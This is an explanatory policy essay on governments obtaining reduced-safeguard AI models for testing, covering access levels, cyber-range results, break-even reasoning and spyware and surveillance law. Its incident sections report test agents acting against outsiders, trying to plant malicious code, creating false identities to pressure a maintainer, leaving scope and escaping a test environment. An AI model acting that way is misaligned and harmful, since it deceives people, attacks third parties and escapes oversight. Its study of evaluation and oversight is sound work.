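# Government acquisition of dangerous AI capabilities for testing and evaluation

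## What a government acquires for testing

Governments acquire some dangerous tools to measure the tools' capabilities and prepare defences against them. Police and intelligence agencies have obtained phone spyware and methods of breaking into computers on these grounds, and defence laboratories have obtained or made pathogens. AI models are the newest addition. In the United States, a company can give a new model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Department of Commerce, before releasing it. The company may supply a version that seldom or never refuses requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack. CAISI's staff then ask for that help and record how far the model gets. Developers provide such versions "frequently", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), and CAISI had by then completed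 more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

During a test, a government office can use an AI system in a form that its maker would not offer to the public. What the office holds during the test and what it keeps afterwards vary considerably between arrangements.

### Basic terms

A dangerous capability is a tool, model or body of knowledge that gives its holder a practical way to cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making a pathogen. Knowledge alone can qualify, such as a set of laboratory instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change every few months as newer ones are released.

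Most of the public evidence on dangerous capabilities in frontier models concerns hacking. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into or control a system. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has had no time to fix. Spyware is software that secretly copies messages, calls or location data from a person's device, and the more expensive kinds get onto phones through zero-day exploits.

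AI developers have begun to set thresholds for this sort of ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its published account of the model's safety tests.

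Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to keep a model from giving dangerous help. The developer trains the model itself to refuse, and adds protections around it, such as classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them) and the monitoring and banning of accounts. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls a version of a model with no safeguards "helpful only". The broader term "reduced-safeguard model" means a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests, or none, so that testers can see its full ability.

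A model's protections can greatly lower its test scores. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to write proof-of-concept exploits, the model completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under standard protections and 92 per cent under the looser protections that the company applies to vetted security professionals. The lower figure mostly reflects the protections, so a tester who had only that figure would know almost nothing about the model's ability to write exploits.

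Besides removing a model's safeguards, testers need to do elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did the elicitation poorly, and they cannot tell which from the score alone.

### The bodies that test

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, so people outside CAISI may have access to a model lent to it.

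The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is best known for its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. AISI builds the harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cyber agency, opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Under an executive order of June 2026, the NSA's director decides which models are advanced enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is unusual among the testers because it routinely gathers intelligence from foreign networks.

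The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice that accompanies those rules calls on companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. The outside evaluators also do not have to be public bodies.

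### Buying, licensing, building and borrowing

A government that buys a capability acquires the capability itself. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for a method of unlocking the iPhone of one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The FBI wanted the method for a criminal investigation, not a test, but an agency that buys an exploit to study it makes the same kind of transaction. In either case, the seller cannot take the knowledge back.

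A licence lets the buyer use a product, usually for a fixed period, while the seller keeps some control over it. The best-known example justified on testing grounds is the FBI's licence for Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Federal agencies can obtain AI models on similar commercial terms. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to them through a service that has the government's security authorisation for cloud products, but with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

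Agencies also build hazards themselves. In 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, working for the US Department of Homeland Security, devised a cyberattack on diesel generators and carried it out on a real one. They opened and closed its circuit breakers out of step with the power grid until they wrecked it. Nobody outside the government had to agree to the test, and no outside owner could stop it.

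Evaluators of closed frontier models mostly depend on developers to lend them access, and a developer may refuse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to AISI while granting access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials voiced concern about a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies. Access can also end early for reasons unrelated to the test. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between the company and the Trump administration, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

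### A ladder of possession for AI models

"Access" to a model can mean several things. According to Defense One, an agency might use the model through a service that the company controls, run a version inside a government environment, or receive it for security testing. Arrangements that give the agency more leave the developer with less control.

| What the evaluator has | What it can do | What the developer can see | Whether the developer can withdraw it |
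|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with safeguards | Send requests and read answers, much as a customer does | Requests and answers, unless the agreement limits logging | Yes, at once |
| Hosted access without safeguards | The same, with refusals or classifiers off | The same | Yes, at once |
| A copy inside a government network | Run the model on secret material | Whatever the government chooses to report | Only with the government's cooperation, or through an expiry date built into the copy |
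| The weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Run, inspect, copy and alter the model | Nothing | No; at most it can obtain a promise to delete |
| A model that the evaluator has trained further | Use abilities that the developer never offered and may never have tested | The training data, if training runs on the developer's servers; otherwise nothing | On the developer's servers, yes; otherwise no |

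*Hosted access with safeguards* lets an evaluator test whether a product's protections stop harmful requests and whether they interfere with harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra. The model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra allowed 95.3 per cent of the benign requests. This form of access is a poor guide to what the model could do without its protections. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may keep evaluators from running a test often enough to get a statistically significant result.

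AISI evaluates a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. It measured GPT-5.5's hacking ability on cyber ranges and assessed OpenAI's safeguards in a separate exercise, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

*Hosted access without safeguards* lets testers measure a model's ability more directly. AISI used models with their cyber safeguards off for its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a network connection but no login details for the central systems, and their only objective was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve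 Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier for the models: no human defenders were watching, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Other conditions may have held the models back, since AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the more pressing question for many threats. To answer it, an evaluator needs a study with human participants, whatever its access to the model.

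Developers do not always make full use of their ability to see activity on the models they host. In July 2026 AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off, and the model took actions on the open internet outside the scope of the test. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI's own security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, and AISI informed the company on 3 August. OpenAI does not mention any earlier alarm on its side.

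*A copy inside a government network* is necessary when the test material is secret. An evaluator cannot send a classified question about weapons design or a map of a military network to a company's server. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, and CAISI will test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. NIST does not specify whether the weights are moved to the government's machines or the company runs the model on its own cleared system, which greatly affects how much control the developer keeps. A sealed copy, which the government can run but not open, reveals no more about the model's inner workings than the hosted service would. It can also become outdated, because the developer may keep changing the model before release.

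*The weights* allow everything the lower steps allow, and also let an evaluator examine and alter the model's activations (the internal signals it produces while working). Charnock and colleagues cite work in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning missed entirely. An evaluator with the weights can also repeat a test years later on an identical model, and can find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, including whether the model's trained-in refusals could be removed. Testing the weights alone does not show how safe the commercial product is, because its classifiers, account monitoring and bans are separate from them.

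Governments don't need a loan to test open-weight models, because the developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CAISI has examined one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025 and found a narrower gap in a later comparison. It cautioned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

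*A model that the evaluator has trained further* gives the most reliable upper bound on ability, because further training can bring out what prompting does not. It also comes closest to what a well-funded adversary could build by adapting the weights. But the more expert material the evaluator trains it on, the more the score reflects that material rather than the model the developer built. The result is also a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the released version.

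Deeper testing does not always require fuller possession of a model. Charnock and colleagues classify access by depth of inspection rather than by who holds the model, and much of what they call grey-box access can run through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, an arrangement they call structured access. It can include training the model on the evaluator's own data and seeing log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates of how likely each possible next piece of text is. Log-probabilities let a tester work out how often a dangerous answer would occur without waiting for one to appear. Structured access weakens the case for handing weights to governments, but the more protective technical tools are still slow on large computations, an evaluator can infer some design secrets from log-probabilities, and an interface on a company's servers cannot be used for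 classified material.

The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues judge that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A government that held a model's weights for three days might well learn less than one with a month of hosted access.

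### What testing leaves behind

A test of a dangerous capability also produces dangerous things, and withdrawing the model does nothing to remove them from the tester's computers.

The most obvious acquisition is working exploits. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and supervised it without giving hints. After 29 hours the model had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had adapted the chain to the official release. Irregular, a private security laboratory, gave the model 226 challenges in real software and hardware. It solved 86, some by using zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that one flaw, in what was then the latest version of a piece of server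 software, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the machine.

OpenAI reported its findings to the software's maintainers, and Irregular is disclosing its own. Until the fixes reach users, whoever ran the test has a working way to attack them. The same is true of government evaluators whenever they test on real software. Testing on a simulated network carries less risk, but some remains. On Zero Energy, the models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, and techniques can carry over to other networks.

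Testers also accumulate records of successful attacks on the models. A jailbreak is a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, and OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the full sequence of each attack so that it can reproduce and fix the weakness. Until the weakness is fixed, the record amounts to a set of instructions for misuse. After that it is harmless, unless the same attack works on other companies' models.

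Agent software is the program around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work for hours towards a goal. Evaluators write it to elicit a model's capabilities, but good agent software makes a model more effective for anyone, and testers can reuse it with newer models. Cairn, for example, is an open-source framework that directs AI agents in authorised security testing. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers used agents directed by Cairn to exploit a zero-day in a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts. No government made Cairn, and its developers had published it for anyone to use, but an evaluator's private agent software would be useful to a thief in the same way.

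Expert question sets are perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. To find out whether a model can help with laboratory work, evaluators need questions whose answers are not on the internet, so they pay specialists to write down what they know from practice. One such set at OpenAI consists of 156 questions on 52 laboratory protocols, written by scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics. That set measures general laboratory skill, but others test more directly for dangerous abilities. SecureBio tests whether models can devise ways past the screening meant to catch dangerous genetic orders. A version of GPT-6 Astra without biological safeguards produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks, although its reviewers had doubts about the method's efficiency and reliability. Unlike a software flaw, which its maker can repair after a test exposes it,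 the information in biology question sets and model answers cannot be repaired and remains just as useful to a reader years later.

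## Why states say they must hold a hazard to test it

Governments accept the risks of keeping exploits, attack records and expert question sets because they believe they cannot prepare for a threat without examining it. They seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from the statements of governments, their testing bodies and analysts who support them, it has five premises:

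1. The threat is real, or soon will be.
2. Indirect study (the maker's own reports, protected versions of the product, published evidence) misjudges the threat.
3. The state itself must do the testing.
4. The state can keep what it holds safe.
5. The state will keep to the testing purpose.

The argument depends on all five. For example, a government would have little reason to hold a model that a private laboratory could test just as well, however serious the threat.

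### The threat is real or near

Supporters can point to real cases of hacking by AI, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely on its own. In July 2026, an AI model discovered new software flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a contractor with a commercial interest in alarm about such attacks. The July break-in also began in a test, so it illustrates the risks of testing as much as it supports the case for it.

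Models' measured abilities have also risen. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the same model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

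Sceptics reply that ability in a test is different from harm in the world. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Governments answer that they have to test before the harm arrives for the results to be useful. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the body that became AISI, gives the aim of keeping the country from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI.

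The argument that a state must hold a hazard to test it is reasonable for hacking, where the attacks have already started. It is much weaker for a hazard nobody has built yet. An official can always suppose that an enemy might make a certain weapon, and a state could use that possibility to justify making almost anything for study.

### Indirect study misjudges the threat

Protections can hide most of a model's ability, as GPT-6 Astra's two exploit-writing scores showed, and they can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get round its safeguards against hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, is also the better hacker, so an evaluator who counted only the successful requests might rank the two the wrong way round, because a refusal does not show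 whether a model could have done the task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success proves a model can do at least that much.

The Zero Energy test shows what an evaluator can learn once the safeguards are off. AISI spent five months building the test network with the security company SpecterOps. The network imitates a company with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research divisions, a dedicated machine for administrators, and security software on its computers. Zorz reports that, to win, a model had to recover the scrambled form in which Windows stores the research administrator's password.

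Both Astra models won every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, compared with $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took almost three times as long. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

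The router error makes the result less impressive than the perfect record suggests, because it let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, normally the first stage of an attack. The network was also small, its security updates dated from before September 2026, and it had none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so the error alone cannot explain the wins.

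OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" before AISI published its results, and AISI thinks the results support that rating. A government that had trusted OpenAI's account instead of testing the models would have reached the right conclusion. AISI's test added an independent check and an estimate of the time and money that one kind of attack would take.

Published evidence can also reveal a lot about a model's capabilities. The research organisation Epoch AI held no secret material when it assessed Mythos Preview in June for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and plotted the index over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

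Epoch AI could not settle whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An evaluator could separate the model's skill from the spending by giving several models the same budget, but it would need access to those models.

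Epoch AI's review only partly substitutes for direct testing. Its index includes results from AISI's hacking challenges and cyber ranges, as well as figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own models. Some early comparisons understated Mythos Preview's capabilities because they used a preliminary version, and these changed after AISI and others tested the version that Anthropic released to its partners in April. Outsiders could judge the model from public evidence because people with privileged access had produced and published much of that evidence. Such a review can work without every government holding the model, as long as someone does.

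Holding a model doesn't guarantee a good estimate of its risk. Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness (agent software) then closed the gap. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". An evaluator with full access and poor agent software could therefore do worse than one with ordinary access and good software.

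### The state must do the testing itself

Developers already look for the same dangers and sometimes act on what they find. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary tests of its forthcoming model, Astra, could not rule out the Critical level. The company delayed the release as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Private laboratories can measure the same abilities. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved about two and a half times as many of its challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models' results on Zero Energy also differed widely. But these laboratories work on terms agreed with the developer, who can choose which ones to invite.

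The usual argument against relying on developers to test their own models is that they have an interest in the results. For example, OpenAI's published accounts describe GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings come from different simulations and may both be correct, but someone who read only OpenAI's account would have missed AISI's finding.

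This is an argument for independent testing, which a university or nonprofit could also provide. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* credits outside evaluators of every kind, "governments or other third parties", with checking companies' claims, improving safety and advancing the science of testing. It names only one benefit specific to state bodies, which is their ability to bring national security expertise and information to a test.

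Testing within government limits how many organisations hold sensitive information. To judge whether a model would help an attacker, an evaluator needs to know how the attack would work and who might attempt it, and AISI notes that this information is often highly sensitive. A state could give security clearances to a private laboratory's staff and have them do the testing, as defence ministries do with contractors, but another organisation would then hold the information.

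Supporters also argue that officials learn from doing the work. AISI tracks how fast hacking capabilities are improving, partly so that the National Cyber Security Centre can advise businesses, and after the Zero Energy result the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Officials could have given the same advice based on a private laboratory's result, if they had trusted it and understood it well enough to act quickly. The case for state testing is therefore strongest where the test material is secret, while for general hacking skill it depends on how much the government trusts other testers.

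### The state can keep what it holds safe

Most of the optimism about custody rests on comparison with other industries. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could leak what it learns about a model's weak points, or use a version without safeguards for a cyberattack. They consider leaks unlikely and think familiar precautions can reduce the risk, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's job requires, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents on site. Auditors and inspectors in other industries already work under such rules. Evaluators of frontier AI have a much shorter record, and governments have lost dangerous holdings before.

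GPT-5.6 Sol's activity outside its test in July 2026 was part of a larger incident, which is serious evidence against the premise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure the human maintainer who had to approve the change, but the maintainer refused.

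AISI points out that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the agents did not break out of their isolated machines. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert and have found no resulting real-world harm. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

This reply is only partly reassuring. The behaviour began three days before the alert, which general security monitoring raised after detecting traffic through an anonymity network. No monitoring covered the test itself. AISI also concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. No outsider obtained either model, but a tester can keep a dangerous model secure and still cause harm if the test reaches people outside it.

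### The testing purpose will hold

Supporters can point to how the testing bodies are set up. AISI publishes many of its results, and CAISI belongs to an institute that mainly does measurement. Neither runs intelligence operations, so neither has an obvious use for a stolen password or a foreign official's messages, and both have less temptation to misuse the capabilities they test than an intelligence agency does.

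Access often extends beyond testing bodies. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that the NSA and Commerce's testing institute were among the agencies that already had Mythos Preview while the White House and Anthropic were negotiating over it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps defend American networks, did not have it. If defence were the main reason for holding the model, that agency would seem an obvious recipient.

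Defenders of the arrangement can argue that the NSA also protects government systems and needs to know what an attacker could do with the same model. But the testers' purposes go beyond safety. NIST says one aim of CAISI's agreements is to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A country that wants to know whether its models can out-hack a rival's is assessing them as weapons as well as hazards. A single Booz Allen report calls for both continuous measurement of AI capability and faster work on AI for offence and defence.

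Even if the state kept to testing, other states could not easily verify this and might build hazards of their own in response. The premise is therefore a prediction about how institutions will behave over many years, which test results cannot support.

### Paying the makers of the threat

A government that buys spyware or exploits to study them may increase the danger, because the money pays for the developers' next round of research and a respectable customer may help them find others. Unless the contract gives the buyer sole rights, the seller can offer the same method to a government that will use it against journalists. High prices may also tempt a researcher who finds a flaw to sell it instead of reporting it to the software's maker.

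Those who buy exploits for testing usually reply that their share of the market is small and that police and intelligence agencies would sustain it without them. Only buyers who report the flaw to the software's maker can add that doing so makes the exploit worthless to every other customer once users install the repair. Both arguments have some force, but the seller already has its money and an incentive to look for the next flaw. A small purchase by an important government may also matter more for the seller's reputation than for its revenue.

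The objection is strongest where the state has a free alternative. Investigators can learn a good deal about spyware by examining infected phones, which earns the spyware's maker nothing. But a phone holds only the part of the system that reaches the victim. A government that buys a licence to see the rest should be able to explain what it needs to learn.

Borrowing an AI model for a test raises the problem less directly, because frontier developers get their main income elsewhere. But governments are becoming customers for models with fewer restrictions. Axios reports that during the negotiations over Mythos Preview, OpenAI was approaching federal, state and international government offices about deploying its competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Such purchases give developers a commercial reason to make their models better at hacking, however the agencies intend to use them.

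### A break-even rule

A rough calculation shows how the premises fit together. Testing a held hazard is worth it if

**q × D > p × H + M**

Here q is the chance that the test changes a decision, and D is the harm that the changed decision avoids. p is the chance of a leak, H is the added harm if one happens, and M is the expected harm from the state's own misuse. The left side covers the need for the test (the first three premises), and the right side covers the expected harm from holding the hazard (the last two).

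Suppose that q is 0.3, D is 100 and H is 200. These numbers and those below are illustrative, and any consistent units will do. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the chance of a leak is 0.05, the expected harm is 10 + M, so the test is worth doing if M is below 20. If the chance of a leak is 0.40, the expected harm is 80 + M, so the test is a mistake even for a government that would never misuse anything. With no misuse, the test is worth doing only if the chance of a leak is below 0.15.

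| Illustrative case | Benefit (q × D) | Leak cost (p × H) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful holder, p = 0.05 | 30 | 10 | Worth it if M is below 20 |
| Careless holder, p = 0.40 | 30 | 80 | Not worth it |
| Careful holder, but others would usually have found the danger, q = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Not worth it |
| Careful holder who keeps the hazard for five years, p = 0.05 each year | 30 | 45 | Not worth it |

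The third row shows why substitutes matter, because q should include only decisions that would have gone differently without the state's test. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own testing, so a government evaluator could not count that delay, though it could count defensive measures that companies adopted because an official body had warned them.

In the last row, the benefit comes once, when the test informs a decision, but the risk of a leak recurs each year. An annual risk of 5 per cent becomes about 23 per cent over five years. With these numbers, the expected harm from a leak exceeds the benefit in the fourth year. A holder can avoid most of that harm by deleting the hazard when the test ends. Testing a model on the developer's servers avoids some of it from the start, because the evaluator has no weights to lose.

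The rule leaves out some harms. A government that buys from an exploit seller should add the harm from funding the market to the right side, and one that runs agents with internet access should add the chance that they attack someone. Nobody can measure most of these quantities well, so the rule is more useful for finding where two people disagree. For example, one may think the test will change nothing, while the other distrusts the holder.

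H, the harm a leak would do, depends on what everyone else already has. For an open-weight model it is close to zero, because a thief could download the same file. For a closed model's hacking ability, it may shrink within a year or so as public models catch up, provided that defenders use the time to repair their systems. A recipe for a dangerous pathogen stays useful to a thief for far longer. If H for such a recipe were 100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak would mean an expected harm of 100, more than three times the benefit in the example.

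## How law separates testing from operational use

A government that promises to hold a dangerous capability only for testing needs a rule that separates testing from operational use, meaning use against a real target to gain information or access or to cause an effect. Lawmakers have written such rules for spyware, wiretapping equipment, military prototypes, germs and nerve agents. The rules variously depend on whether the target consented, what purpose the holder states, how much it holds, how long the test lasts, who has custody and what happens to the results. The same activity can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

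### Consent and stated purpose

*Executive Order 14093* (Biden, 2023) barred federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the US government or a significant risk of misuse by foreigners. Section 5(i) defines operational use as gaining "remote access to a computer" without "the consent of the user, administrator, or owner" to take its contents, record through it or track its location. An agency's wider reasons for the intrusion don't affect whether it meets this part of the definition.

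The last sentence of the definition brings those reasons back in. It excludes every use that section 2(l) describes, namely "testing, research, analysis, cybersecurity, or the development of countermeasures", along with criminal investigations into the sale or use of the spyware itself. The stated purpose of a use therefore overrides its effect. An agent who secretly copies a stranger's messages to read them is making operational use of the spyware, but an agent who copies them to test how well the spyware works is not, although the stranger loses just as much.

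Ordinary laboratory testing hardly needs this exemption. An agency that infects its own phone has the owner's consent, so the definition does not cover the test. The exemption matters mainly when nobody with a right to consent has done so. This can happen in some genuine tests, such as when spyware reaches a test phone through the servers of a messaging company that has not agreed to carry it. But section 2(l) goes well beyond such cases, because it sets no limit on whose device an agency may enter, how long a test may last or what happens to the material collected.

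The order also does not define "analysis" or "cybersecurity". Because "analysis" appears in a list that ends with countermeasures, it most naturally means analysis of the spyware, but a less scrupulous agency might read it as analysis of the data the spyware collects. Private citizens generally cannot enforce an executive order in court, so the executive branch decides what the terms mean.

An agency's choice of label also decides how much scrutiny it faces.

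| Stage | Spyware for operational use | Spyware for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | The agency reviews intelligence on the spyware and its vendor | The same |
| Approval | One of six senior officials certifies that the risks are not significant | None |
| Notice to the president's national security adviser | Before use, with a wait of up to seven days | Within 45 days after purchase |
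| Afterwards | Reassessment when new information arrives, and a yearly report | Nothing further, if the agency holds spyware only for testing |

The notice of a test purchase required by section 4(b) must describe "the purpose and authorized uses" of the spyware, which gives the White House a written statement to compare with the agency's later conduct. But the notice may arrive six weeks after the agency has paid, and the order gives the adviser no express power to refuse the purchase. An agency that moves from testing to operations has to go through certification and advance notice, but the agency itself decides when its use has become operational.

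Under the order, an agency that has judged a piece of spyware too risky to use also may not ask a third party to use it, or directly enable one to do so. The order's definition of operational use includes this indirect use.

The order remained in force after the administration that issued it left office. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, maker of the phone spyware Graphite. The government paused the contract the next month to review whether it complied with the order, according to Michigan Public (2026), and revived it in August 2025. In a 1 April 2026 letter to members of Congress, ICE (2026) wrote that its parent department, Homeland Security, complies with all the order's requirements. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, had approved the "operational use" of a spyware tool against drug traffickers and foreign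 terrorist organisations, and wrote that he had certified its compliance. Wyoming Public Media (2026) reported in May that ICE's relationship with Paragon had ended.

Lyons's certification would not by itself satisfy the order, which allows only six officials to certify operational use. The Secretary of Homeland Security is one of them, but the head of ICE is not, and the secretary may not delegate the task. Either the secretary also certified the spyware or the department did not follow the procedure.

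ICE openly called its use operational and so did not rely on the testing exemption, but members of Congress still learned little. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee complained that the department had acknowledged a "specific tool" without supplying the documents lawmakers had requested. Senator Gary Peters asked ICE for every notice and report it had filed under section 4 of the order, in a letter dated 23 July and published by HSGAC (2026), the Senate committee that oversees the department. Committee staff had been asking for a briefing since December 2025 and had received no substantive reply.

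Test purchases leave little public record. Agencies publish no figures on their hacking comparable to those on wiretaps, according to SC Media's *Senator Wyden seeks review of federal law enforcement hacking tools* (2026), and Wyden has asked Congress's audit office for an unclassified report on how agencies acquire, secure and use such tools. Without such a report, outsiders cannot tell how often agencies have relied on the testing exemption or whether they kept to it.

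Most dangerous AI capabilities probably fall outside the order. It covers a commercially supplied "end-to-end software suite" that gives its user remote access to computers. A single exploit does not fit that description, nor does a tool that an agency builds for itself. A general-purpose model that can break into computers when asked is also a poor fit, although a company could build a qualifying product around one. The order binds only federal agencies, not city or state police.

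The consent test would still work well for AI models because it depends on who owns the computer under attack, not on whether a person or a model is attacking it. Its weakness with AI agents is that the target can change during a run. In AISI's July 2026 incident, agents in some runs acted against parties outside the exercise. A rule based on the evaluator's stated purpose would have classified those runs as testing throughout. A rule based on consent would have excluded the actions against outsiders, but only after they had happened, unless the evaluator had also blocked the agents' access to everyone who had not consented.

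A buyer's stated purpose is harder to check for a general-purpose model than for spyware, because the same account can be used for both testing and intrusion. Access to logs reduces the problem by letting inspectors read the instructions given to the model, which are much better evidence of the user's purpose than the description in a purchase notice.

### Limits on time, disclosure and retention

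A much older American law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, permits testing on people who have not consented, under certain conditions. The act governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes within the United States and normally requires a judge to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Its testing clause (*Issuance of order*, 50 U.S.C. 1805(g)) lets officials intercept real communications without a judge's order "solely to" learn what their equipment can do. A receiver that works in a laboratory may fail amid the radio traffic of a city, so engineers sometimes need to test it there.

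The clause sets these conditions:

- The surveillance may not target the communications of any particular person.
- It must be unreasonable to get consent from the people whose communications the equipment picks up.
- The test may cover no more, and last no longer, than is necessary to determine what the equipment can do. It may exceed ninety days only with the Attorney General's prior approval.
- Only test personnel may see the contents of the communications, and they may use them only to judge the equipment.
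- They must destroy the contents before the test ends or immediately afterwards.

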